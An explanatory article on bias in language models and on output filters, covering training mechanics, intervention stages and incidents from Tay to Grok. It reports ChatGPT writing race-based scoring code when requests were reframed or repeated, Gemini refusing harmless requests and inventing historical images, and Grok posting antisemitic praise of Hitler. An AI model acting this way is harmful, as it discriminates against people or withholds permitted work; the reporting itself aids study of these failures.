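# Bias filters on language model outputs: how the controversy arose and why correcting outputs leaves the model unchanged

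## How language models learn associations, and where they can be corrected

A bias filter is a program that checks a language model's text for prejudice against women, religious minorities, ethnic groups and others before users see it. The filter blocks, rewrites or replaces text it classifies as biased, but it does not change the model. Companies have often turned to such filters after language models gave racist, sexist or politically slanted answers in public. Critics object that a filter hides the bias without removing its cause. Judging that objection requires knowing how a model comes to associate a group of people with a trait or a job, and at which points a developer can intervene.

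### From text to probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next word. It can write an essay or answer a question by repeating these steps.

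Because the model draws each word according to its probabilities, the same question can get different answers. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all the answers it could produce to one input. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each computed from the words before it. A user who asks a question sees only one draw from this distribution.

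The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers set during training. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. The model converts each word into a long list of numbers, then transforms that list through many layers. A learned representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a trained model encodes a word, a person or an idea. This activity changes with every input, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

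Developers set the weights mainly in pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, mostly from the web. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 0.82 if that word is "all", which the model gave a probability of 0.44, and 2.53 if it is "that", which the model gave 0.08. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next word at each position.

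Jurafsky and Martin list some of what a model can learn this way: that peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Their last example is "The professor said that he". Suppose a collection holds 100 sentences that begin "The professor said that", of which 80 continue with "he" and 20 with "she". A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives "he" 0.8 and "she" 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.50, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the weights towards values that give "he" a probability of 0.8. This can happen without any sentence stating that professors are men, and the training procedure cannot distinguish this regularity from the one about square roots. The model uses the same weights for all sentences, so the association can carry over to sentences about professors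 that are not in the collection.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, looked for this pattern in a real model, OLMo 7B, whose developers published its training text along with its weights. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words, "homemaker" most of all, at 84.8%. The researchers then gave the model openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and counted the gendered words in what it wrote. The pre-trained model reproduced the imbalance and exaggerated it. The average distance from an even split was 0.25 in the text and 0.35 in the outputs. This is a correlation across occupations in one model, and nobody retrained the model on altered text to see what would change. The pronoun arithmetic would still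 lead us to expect the match, but the exaggeration needs some other explanation. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, report that models learn such associations very early in pre-training.

After pre-training, a model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, usually on instructions paired with good responses and then on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. This further training, called post-training, can use examples, human preferences or rewards. Like pre-training, it changes the weights, and it can shift associations considerably. In the study by Thaler and colleagues, a version of OLMo trained on instructions scored 0.21 instead of 0.35, and a version also trained on preferences over-represented women in most occupations. Part of that shift may come from the test, since the researchers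 had to test the post-trained versions with questions and the original with unfinished sentences.

### What counts as bias

A language model is biased if it systematically describes or treats social groups differently in ways that the facts of the case do not justify. A single answer cannot show that a difference is systematic, because it is only one sample of the answers the model could give. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022) describes a more reliable check, which is to give the model a sentence such as "I have a friend who is a firefighter" and compare the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" as the next word.

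The clause about facts is harder to apply. If most firefighters in a country are men, a model that predicts "he" may be biased or may simply be accurate. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) separates two comparisons. The descriptive one compares the model with the actual workforce, using official statistics from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The normative one compares it with an ideal, such as equal numbers of women and men. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. OLMo's training text falls short even on the descriptive comparison, since women appear in it less often than American labour statistics would predict. The model's task also matters, because a workforce statistic may justify a guess about an unnamed firefighter but cannot justify a lower rating for a particular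 woman who has applied for the job.

Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of harm in their often-cited survey, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*. Representational harm lies in the description itself, such as a slur, a stereotype that ties Muslims to terrorism, or the reply "I'm sorry to hear that" to a man who says he is an autistic father. Allocational harm is an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, as when a model that screens job applications favours one group. Demeaning descriptions can also contribute to unequal decisions.

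A filter can catch a slur, but it may miss an unequal decision that leaves no trace in the text. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to name a person's occupation from a biography, while the researchers changed only the first name. The models made more mistakes when the name went against the occupation's gender stereotype. They tended to get pastors wrong when the name was strongly feminine, and dietitians when it was masculine. Each wrong answer was an ordinary job title, so someone reading it alone would have had no reason to object.

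### Where a developer can step in

Gallegos and colleagues sort the remedies into four stages. Pre-processing, their term for one of these stages, changes what goes into the model, either the training text or the prompt. A developer can drop documents, give some more weight, or add a copy of each sentence with the genders swapped. In the invented collection about professors, swapping would add 20 sentences with "he" and 80 with "she", making 100 of each. The best probability for the model to learn for each pronoun would then be 0.5.

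In-training methods change the training process but not the training text. One method adds a second penalty, equal to the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two pronouns' probabilities. The penalty is 1.39 when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and it is zero only when they are equal. The survey also classes preference training as an in-training method.

Intra-processing changes how a trained model runs without training it further. Temperature, a setting unrelated to bias, shows how much this can change a model's output. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, where the model's weights never change, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally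 likely. Some methods against bias intervene at the same point by forbidding listed words or lowering the scores of words that a classifier links to abuse. Steering, in which a developer alters the model's internal activity while it runs, is also intra-processing. One method in the survey removes information about gender or religion from the model's internal summary of the text before the model computes each next word.

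The survey's last stage, post-processing, edits the finished text and needs no access to the model. A typical program replaces the gendered words in an answer with neutral ones.

| Remedy | What it changes | Stage in the survey | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | The text the model learns from | Pre-processing | Yes, through the training that follows |
| Preference training | The model | In-training | Yes |
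| System prompt | The input | Pre-processing | No |
| Steering | Internal activity during a run | Intra-processing | No |
| Blocking words, reranking answers | The choice among possible outputs | Intra-processing | No |
| Rewriting | The finished text | Post-processing | No |

Output filters don't fit neatly into one stage of this scheme. Gallegos and colleagues use the term post-processing only for rewriting, and they place programs that rerank candidate answers, or replace a flagged reply with a harmless one, a stage earlier. But discarding a finished answer leaves the model unchanged, just as editing it does. For the dispute about filters, it works better to define post-processing more widely, as any change made to a model's output after the model has computed it, with the weights left unchanged. A bias filter is then a post-processing step that blocks, replaces, reranks or rewrites outputs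 judged to be biased. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) uses a still wider definition, which includes changes to the choice of each word because they don't update parameters (another name for weights).

Researchers use other labels less consistently. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, "instruction tuning" is training that changes the weights, while in the survey it mostly means adding words to the prompt. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) uses "post-training" for further training on fairer data, but *Simulating a Bias Mitigation Scenario in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for a stage that it later calls post-processing, in which methods adjust a model's predictions. The classification of prompts also varies. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) groups them with changes to word probabilities rather than changes to the data.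 Because usage varies this much, a company's statement that it has corrected bias "after training" could refer to many methods, so it is useful to ask whether the weights changed.

### Post-training, system prompts and post-processing

If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.8 after "The professor said that", its developer can use post-training to try to make the probabilities more even. The developer trains the model on many pairs of answers in which people preferred the one that assumed no gender. This changes the weights, and the model may then give "he" a probability of 0.5 for everyone who runs it, without further correction. Only experiments can show whether the old association is gone from the model or has only stopped affecting this sentence.

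A system prompt is an instruction from the developer, such as "Do not assume a person's gender", that the service places ahead of every user's message, normally out of sight. These prompts can be long. The one for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, ran to 1,700 words. The model now computes its probabilities from a longer input, and the probability of "he" may well drop. But as Jurafsky and Martin point out, prompting changes only the context and the activity inside the network. If the developer deletes the instruction, the model gives "he" a probability of 0.8 again.

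With post-processing, the model receives the same input, still gives "he" a probability of 0.8, and usually picks it. A second program then changes "he" to "they", so the reader sees a neutral sentence even though the model's probabilities haven't changed.

These differences matter most when someone gets the model without the service around it. A person who downloads an open model's weights gets the effects of post-training, but not the company's system prompt or filter. A firm that rents access to somebody else's model, by contrast, usually cannot change the weights, so it has to work with prompts and the model's outputs. Gallegos and colleagues consider post-processing suitable for such closed models.

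## How public controversies led companies to filter outputs

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI could change the training of the systems that embarrassed them, unlike firms that rent a model. Between 2016 and 2025 they tried remedies at several stages, and journalists and users often called all of them filters. This has confused the argument, because refusals that come from training look the same to users as refusals that come from a separate program.

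### Tay and Smart Compose

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it the next day, after it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. That Friday Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016) that the team had built in a lot of filtering before the launch but had overlooked a weakness that a group of users exploited together.

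Users could get Tay to repeat what they wrote, so some of its worst posts were their own words. Tay is therefore weak evidence about bias learned from training text, although people often cite it as the first case. It is better evidence about filters, because the ones Microsoft had prepared for the abuse it expected failed to stop what users actually did. Microsoft then shut Tay down entirely rather than changing one part of it.

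Google found its next problem before the product's release. In January 2018, a research scientist at the company was trying out Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. He or she typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the feature suggested "Do you want to meet him?", although nothing in the message gave the investor's sex. A team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds, but none was both unbiased and useful. They then stopped the feature from suggesting any gendered pronouns, as Dave (2018) reported for Reuters in *Fearful of bias, Google blocks gender-based pronouns from new AI tool*. A Google spokesperson told Mashable that the company did this before it launched Smart Compose to users in May 2018.

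This is about as simple as a bias filter gets. The model can still predict "him", but the user never sees the suggestion. The ban applies even where neither pronoun would express a stereotype, so someone who types "I love" may get "you" or "it" but never "him" or "her". Google could accept this because the ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have proposed something, according to the full Reuters story in Global News, *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him' from its new AI*. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering, defended the choice: "The only reliable technique we have is to be conservative."

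That position is reasonable for a feature like Smart Compose, because users can keep typing when it suggests nothing. A translation program has to produce a translation. Google Translate and the tools of Alibaba and Microsoft translated a genderless Turkish sentence meaning "one is a soldier" as "he's a soldier". AI experts wanted the companies to show several possible translations with a disclaimer, which would at least have told users that the gender was a guess. Chatbots, which have to answer almost anything, would soon have the same problem on a much larger scale.

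### GPT-3 and the "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

GPT-3, which OpenAI released to selected researchers and developers in 2020, could continue a text for paragraphs, so its associations could appear in many more ways than through a single pronoun. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, gave it the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained words related to violence. When they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians", the figure was between 13% and 15%.

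The researchers' keyword count was crude. It would include "skill" because the word contains "kill", and a story in which two men order "shots" of vodka. But they used the same list for every religion, and such errors seem unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points. The continuations also varied in their weapons and settings, which suggests that GPT-3 was not copying a handful of headlines. In another test, the model completed an analogy by matching "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. No single stereotyped noun came up as often for any of the other five religious groups.

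Abid and colleagues could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service, so they tried changing the input, which Gallegos and colleagues call pre-processing. They placed a compliment such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the opening. Violent continuations fell from 66% to an average of 46% across 50 adjectives, and to 20% with the six best. The most effective adjectives did not contradict violence. "Luxurious" helped a great deal because it steered the stories towards money and expensive meals, while "calm" made no significant difference. The compliments mostly changed the subject, and the researchers doubted that they were a general solution.

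For InstructGPT, a later model, OpenAI instead used post-training, which changes the weights, to make the model follow instructions and avoid toxic text. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, tried twice to reproduce the earlier result on InstructGPT and found few violent completions and only a weak bias against Muslims. When they added common names associated with each religion to the prompts, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold and the bias against Muslims became significant again. The training had reduced the bias on the kind of prompt that caused the scandal, but was much less effective when names indicated religion.

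By the time Abid and colleagues published, a dispute over the risks of such models had divided Google. On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, announced that Google had forced her out, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Fortune (2020) reported that Google had asked her to withdraw a paper on the ethics of large language models. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave employees a different account in an email that Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced. Dean wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google had accepted her resignation. He also wrote that the paper fell short of the company's standard for publication, partly because it raised concerns about bias without considering recent research on reducing it.

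The two sides disagreed about the remedies as well as about the departure. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) criticised remedies that clean up afterwards and traced the trouble to how developers collect text. They presented the paper on 10 March 2021, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). The developers of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, gathered its training text by following links from Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The developers of GPT-3 then trained a classifier to select web pages that resembled GPT-2's collection. The links that one group of users chose for their own purposes thus influenced what counted as good text for a much larger model.

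Filtering the training data can itself introduce bias. Bender, Gebru and colleagues give the example of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text whose makers discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad words". Most of the words concern sex. One is "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so the list removes pages that gay people wrote for each other along with the pornography. Because the filter acts before training, its errors end up in the weights.

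Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommend choosing training text carefully, and spending heavily on documenting it, instead of weeding out bad text afterwards. Abid and colleagues had called it infeasible to shape a model's associations this way because the collections are so large. GPT-3's filtered text, for example, came to more than 570 gigabytes. Bender, Gebru and colleagues saw this as a reason to question the size of the collections. Neither paper tested whether a carefully chosen collection would produce a fairer model of comparable ability, so the recommendation rests on argument.

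They also pointed out that women and men differ significantly in what they regard as sexual harassment online, so a program that detects it will match some people's judgments and not others'. They argued that writing such a definition into a product is "necessarily political", even when the developer keeps the old norms. The same argument applies to every remedy, at any stage. Conservatives soon made much the same complaint about ChatGPT.

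### ChatGPT in December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up within a week. On 4 December, Steven Piantadosi, who heads the computation and language lab at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a series of its answers on Twitter. ChatGPT generally refused direct requests for offensive content, but when Piantadosi asked for offensive judgments in unusual formats, it wrote short computer programs that made them.

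One program classed people as good scientists only if they were white and male. Another answer implied that a child's life should not be saved if the child was a Black boy, according to The Daily Beast's *OpenAI's Impressive New Chatbot Isn't Immune to Racism* (2022). The Intercept (2022) described a third answer that approved of torture for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran.

The press reports differ slightly. In Alba (2022), *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*, the good scientists are white or Asian men. Both versions may be accurate, since Piantadosi told The Daily Beast that ChatGPT did not do this exactly the same way each time. He published examples but did not report how often they occurred, so readers of the thread could not tell whether ChatGPT produced such code in most attempts or in one of twenty.

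The Intercept's reporter tried similar requests and got similar results. When the reporter asked for code to identify air travellers who might be a security risk, ChatGPT wrote a program that raised the risk score of anyone who was Syrian, Iraqi, Afghan or North Korean. In its example, a fictional American called John Smith, who had visited Syria and Iraq, scored 3, and a fictional Syrian called Ali Mohammad scored 4. At other times ChatGPT refused on the grounds that such a program would be discriminatory and violate people's rights, but it wrote the same code when the reporter repeated the request.

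This last observation bears most directly on Piantadosi's charge. In the thread's first post, which Cassidy Mayo reproduced in *ChatGPT & Me*, he wrote, "Filters appear to be bypassed with simple tricks, and superficially masked," and called what was lurking inside "egregious". The screenshots showed that people could easily get round the safeguards. He had to infer that something prejudiced remained inside the model, but the inference was fairly good. A model would be expected to refuse once and comply the next time if training had made the biased answer less likely but not very unlikely.

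The requests were somewhat loaded, since asking for a program that picks out good scientists by race and gender assumes that race and gender matter. ChatGPT may just have been filling in the blanks, which is a reason not to read the code as its considered opinion of scientists. But the requests didn't specify which race or gender to fill in. ChatGPT supplied "white" and "male" itself, presumably because of what it had learned.

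OpenAI reacted quickly. By the time Alba's newsletter appeared, within days of the launch, ChatGPT was answering the question about scientists by saying it is "not appropriate" to judge them by race or gender. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) recorded that the version of 30 January 2023 also declined to write the discriminatory program, explaining that education, experience and hard work are more relevant. The *Archive* counts this as a sign that ChatGPT was becoming less biased, but it could equally mean that OpenAI had corrected only the reply to one notorious question. Testing which was true would have required new questions, preferably ones that had not been posted on Twitter.

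Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that people press the "thumbs down" button on answers like these to help the system improve. Piantadosi was disappointed that the company was leaving the problem to its users. "What's required is a serious look at the architecture, training data and goals," he told Alba. Architecture here means the structure of the network, and goals are what the training rewards. He told The Daily Beast that a model's output "is never just about the training set", and pointed to the many choices engineers make in design and testing, and to companies' decisions about how to market and release a model.

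Altman's suggestion had one merit, which was that a company can use such ratings for further training, while it could not have rebuilt ChatGPT from new data in a week. But users can't report problems they don't notice. *Public Perceptions of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2023) recounts a test in which ChatGPT wrote performance feedback for workers. It referred to a mechanic and a construction worker as "he", but to a receptionist and a kindergarten teacher as "she". A manager who asked for feedback on one mechanic would see an ordinary paragraph and have no reason to report it.

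### What OpenAI's "filter" was

When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described two safeguards that worked at different stages. The larger one was post-training. OpenAI first trained the model on sample conversations that people had written, then had people rank alternative replies. It used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and adjusted ChatGPT's weights to produce replies with higher scores.

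The second safeguard was a separate classifier, the Moderation API, which warned users about certain kinds of unsafe content or blocked it. OpenAI expected it to miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. The launch post called the classifier an "external content filter", and it is the only one of the two safeguards that is strictly a filter.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 16 February 2023, after many reports of inappropriate answers and errors, according to Bass (2023) in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone that its maker just publicly promised*. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explained that models learn "some of the biases present in those billions of sentences" during pre-training. Human reviewers then rate possible outputs for a range of example inputs, following the company's guidelines. OpenAI can't write a rule for every question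 in advance, so it relies on the model to generalise from the ratings. The company said the process was more like training a dog than ordinary programming.

Most of what people called ChatGPT's filter was therefore training. Piantadosi could not have known exactly how much each of the two safeguards contributed, and it is not clear from either account which one OpenAI used to change the answer about scientists. Only further training would have changed the weights, and the user could not have told whether that had happened.

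Correcting his wording does not refute his charge. Training that rewards good answers to a few thousand examples may weaken an association generally, or it may teach the model to recognise the kinds of question it should refuse. In the second case, requests in an unusual format would get through because they don't resemble the examples. What happened in December 2022 fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Hemmatian and colleagues also found that ChatGPT showed a bias against Muslims many times stronger than InstructGPT's, however they worded the prompts. They suggest that the effect of the earlier correction had weakened as OpenAI continued developing its models. If they are right, even a change to the weights may need repeating with each new version.

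Some critics thought ChatGPT's smooth refusals were themselves a danger. BLOG@CACM's *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness* compared ChatGPT with Tay and with Galactica, a science model that Meta withdrew after three days in November 2022. Tay and Galactica failed so visibly that their makers took them down, whereas ChatGPT, the post argued, created an illusion that the problem was under control. The argument is persuasive about first impressions but less so as a case against the safeguards. A chatbot that usually refuses to write racist code does less harm than one that never refuses, as long as nobody treats the refusals as evidence that the model is unbiased.

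### The complaint that ChatGPT was too cautious

On 3 December 2022, the day before Piantadosi's thread, the investor Marc Andreessen attacked safeguards of any kind. He wrote on Twitter that AI is a tool for people and that "Censoring AI = censoring people". Piantadosi answered in The Intercept that he didn't think censorship applied to a computer program, and that there are plenty of programs nobody should want to write, such as ones that commit fraud. He was right that the program has no right to speak, but Andreessen's better point was about its users. If millions of people come to rely on one company's chatbot for information, they lose whatever the company stops it from telling them, and they may never learn of it.

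On 20 December UnHerd (2022) reported a widespread perception that ChatGPT leaned to the left. David Rozado, a researcher who had given it political questionnaires, thought the most likely cause was training text with too many establishment sources, most of whose staff hold left-liberal views. UnHerd also argued that OpenAI's policies kept the chatbot from stating politically inconvenient facts, even ones that scientists accept. Like Piantadosi, these critics blamed the training text and held OpenAI responsible for what it had built on top of it, though neither side seems to have noticed how much they agreed.

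There was evidence that ChatGPT had a political slant. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) reports that Hartmann and colleagues gave it questions from the Political Compass, an online test of political views, and that its answers best fitted a left-libertarian and strongly environmentalist position. Such questionnaires are a crude measure because they force choices that ordinary users would seldom demand. Rozado's next experiment was more informative. He used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train another model of the GPT-3 family, which he called RightWingGPT, and its position on the test was roughly the opposite of ChatGPT's. An outsider could move a model across the political spectrum with a modest amount of training, so a company's choices in post-training clearly matter, though the experiment did not indicate where a neutral model would sit.

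*Public Perceptions of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* describes it as paradoxical that people called ChatGPT both sexist and politically correct. The two complaints are easier to reconcile if one separates the stages of training. Pre-training can leave a model with a tendency to call mechanics "he", which shows up when a user asks for a staff appraisal. Post-training then teaches the model to decline a joke about women, so a user who asks for one gets a refusal.

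In its February account, OpenAI tried to answer both camps. Its guidelines barred reviewers from favouring any political group, and it described any biases that still emerged as "bugs, not features". The company admitted that ChatGPT refused some requests it should accept and accepted some it should refuse. It proposed to let users customise the system within limits, and to seek public input on those limits because it did not want to make all such decisions alone. OpenAI acknowledged a risk in this proposal, which is that a chatbot that adapts completely to its user may amplify the user's existing beliefs.

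### Gemini's pictures and Grok's posts

A correction can itself produce false results, as happened at Google a year later. In February 2024 users of Gemini, its chatbot, asked for pictures of historical people and got Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and American Founding Fathers who were not white. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, who had defended the pronoun ban in 2018 and was now a senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

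Raghavan did not describe the tuning in detail. Users who got Gemini to show its working found that the service had added words about ethnicity and gender to their requests before passing them to the image generator. This corrects the input, like the compliments that Abid and colleagues added to GPT-3's prompts, so an image model that draws mostly white men when asked for a chief executive will still do so if the added words are removed.

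The addition made sense for a request that gave no details, such as a picture of a doctor. Google's error was to apply it even where the historical facts were known. Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru and was now at the AI company Hugging Face, told the *Washington Post* that Google might be adding such terms behind the scenes, or giving some finished pictures priority over others. She objected that both methods come too late, and said developers should curate the data well from the start. Conservatives concluded that Google had placed its social aims above the facts and hidden the instruction from users. They were right at least that the pictures of the Founding Fathers were plainly false, which Google conceded.

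Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in the opposite direction. It answers users publicly on the social network X, and on 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages there, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI announced that it was removing the posts and had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This was a plan to filter outputs, under which the model might still write such text but the public would not see it.

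On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a longer explanation. It blamed an update to the code that feeds the chatbot, and stressed that the update was independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours the code had included old instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. As a result, Grok had echoed users with extremist views. xAI removed the instructions.

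By this account, both the fault and the main repair were in the input. But none of the published instructions told Grok to praise Hitler, so the content must have come from the posts it was answering, from what the model had learned, or probably from both. Deleting the instructions stopped the behaviour, which shows that they helped to trigger it. It remains unclear how easily another instruction, or another thread of hostile posts, would produce the same material again.

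### Federal rules and the measurement of political bias

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's posts, President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models should be truthful, which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. They should also be ideologically neutral, meaning that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

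The order's leading example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order attributes those pictures to the model's training. If the added words caused them instead, the order is wrong about the stage at which the fault arose. An agency that looked for the fault in the training would not find it, and a supplier could remove the instruction responsible in an afternoon without changing how neutral the underlying model is.

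Supporters can reasonably argue that a government may insist on accuracy in what it pays for. Neutrality is a harder requirement. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the chief ideology to keep out, and it lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among that ideology's concepts. If a developer trains a model to stop associating Muslims with terrorism, most bias researchers would say this corrects an error, but someone who reads the order broadly could call it an ideological adjustment. The order's text does not settle which reading is right, so suppliers have a reason to avoid the subject.

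The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and purchasing, issued its guidance on 11 December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models, and they had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Suppliers must provide model documentation, an acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The order allows suppliers to demonstrate neutrality by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights. These requirements are sensible for companies that want to protect their trade secrets, but the disclosures mostly cover the supplier's instructions to its model and the model's results on the supplier's tests. They reveal much less about the associations the model has learned. The rules also apply only to companies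 that want federal contracts.

On 9 October 2025, OpenAI published its own measurements of political bias. It had written about 500 test questions based on American party platforms and disputed cultural issues, with each topic worded five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A second AI model graded the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, or adopting the question's heated language. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* relays the suggestion that the timing was linked to the July order and the government's size as a customer.

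By OpenAI's figures, its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed signs of political bias. Because most people do not ask ChatGPT about politics, the second figure is a poor measure of bias in its political responses. Strongly charged liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did. A test that used only neutral questions, on which the models did well, would have missed this difference.

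Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines what it means by bias. The faults OpenAI lists concern the chatbot's manner, such as agreeing too eagerly with an angry user, so a calm and balanced answer could avoid all of them and still be wrong. But a company can check manner across hundreds of topics without first deciding which side is right about each. Because OpenAI's score measures manner, it can't distinguish a fair model from one that gives two sides equal space when the evidence favours one of them.

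The National Education Policy Center, an education research group at the University of Colorado, predicted in a commentary that conservatives will accept that ChatGPT is unbiased once it agrees with them, and that everyone else will then call it biased. OpenAI's answer is to make objectivity the default and let users adjust the tone but not the facts. That works when people agree on the facts, as nearly everyone does about the Founding Fathers, but it doesn't help with questions such as whether a model should call an investor "he" because most investors are men.

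## How bias filters work and what they get wrong

However a company defines bias, its filter needs a test that a program can run on text, usually in a fraction of a second. The test may be a list of forbidden words or a second language model that scores text while the first is still generating it. Most research on such tests concerns toxic or hateful language, which only partly overlaps with bias, since an insult need not mention any group and a polite sentence can contain a stereotype.

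### Word blocklists

A blocklist program compares every word of an answer with a list. When it finds a match, it withholds the answer, deletes the word or shows a stock reply. Smart Compose's ban on gendered pronouns amounted to a very short blocklist. Blocklists cost almost nothing to run, and a company can add a word within minutes of a complaint. Anyone who can see the list can work out why the program blocked an answer, which is harder with more elaborate methods.

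A word list matches terms regardless of context, so it flags a slur in a historian's quotation as well as in a racist joke. It also misses prejudice expressed in clean language. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence claiming that people's worth correlates with the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence is plainly racist, but it contains no slur and names no group.

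A list also covers only the insults its compilers thought of. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran several filters, including a list made up mainly of racist and misogynist slurs, over sentences from the web. The list flagged 3.5% of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about people who are not transgender, because it lacks the vocabulary people use against transgender people.

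### Classifiers and thresholds

A classifier is a second model, trained on texts that people have labelled as acceptable or not. It reads a whole passage and returns a score between 0 and 1. Perspective, one of the best known, comes from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, and handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that Perspective's score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how bad it is. The classifier is more certain that a text is toxic if it scores 0.7 than if it scores 0.5, but the higher-scoring text isn't necessarily nastier.

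The developer then chooses a threshold, and the program acts on every text that scores above it. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 answers, of which 100 are biased. At the chosen threshold, the classifier catches 90% of the biased answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 90 biased answers and misses 10, but it also flags 999 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged answers are biased, even though the classifier is fairly good, because harmless answers outnumber biased ones by 999 to 1.

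A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more biased answers through, and reducing both errors would require a better classifier. Suppose a higher threshold cut the error rate on harmless answers to 0.1% but caught only 60% of the biased ones. The program would then block about 100 harmless answers instead of 999, and 38% of what it flagged would be biased, but 40 biased answers would reach users instead of 10.

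Published test results can be misleading about this because researchers often build their tests with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. On such a test, the classifier in the example would be right about 99% of the texts it flagged. Hartmann and colleagues used balanced tests to examine five commercial moderation services in 2024. On a large set of online comments, the most accurate service, Amazon Comprehend, missed 8.1% of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the others. At those rates, the service would catch 92 of the biased answers among the 100,000 and block almost 7,500 harmless ones. The rates may differ for a chatbot's answers, which are probably tamer than comments written by people, but real error rates can be much higher than 1%.

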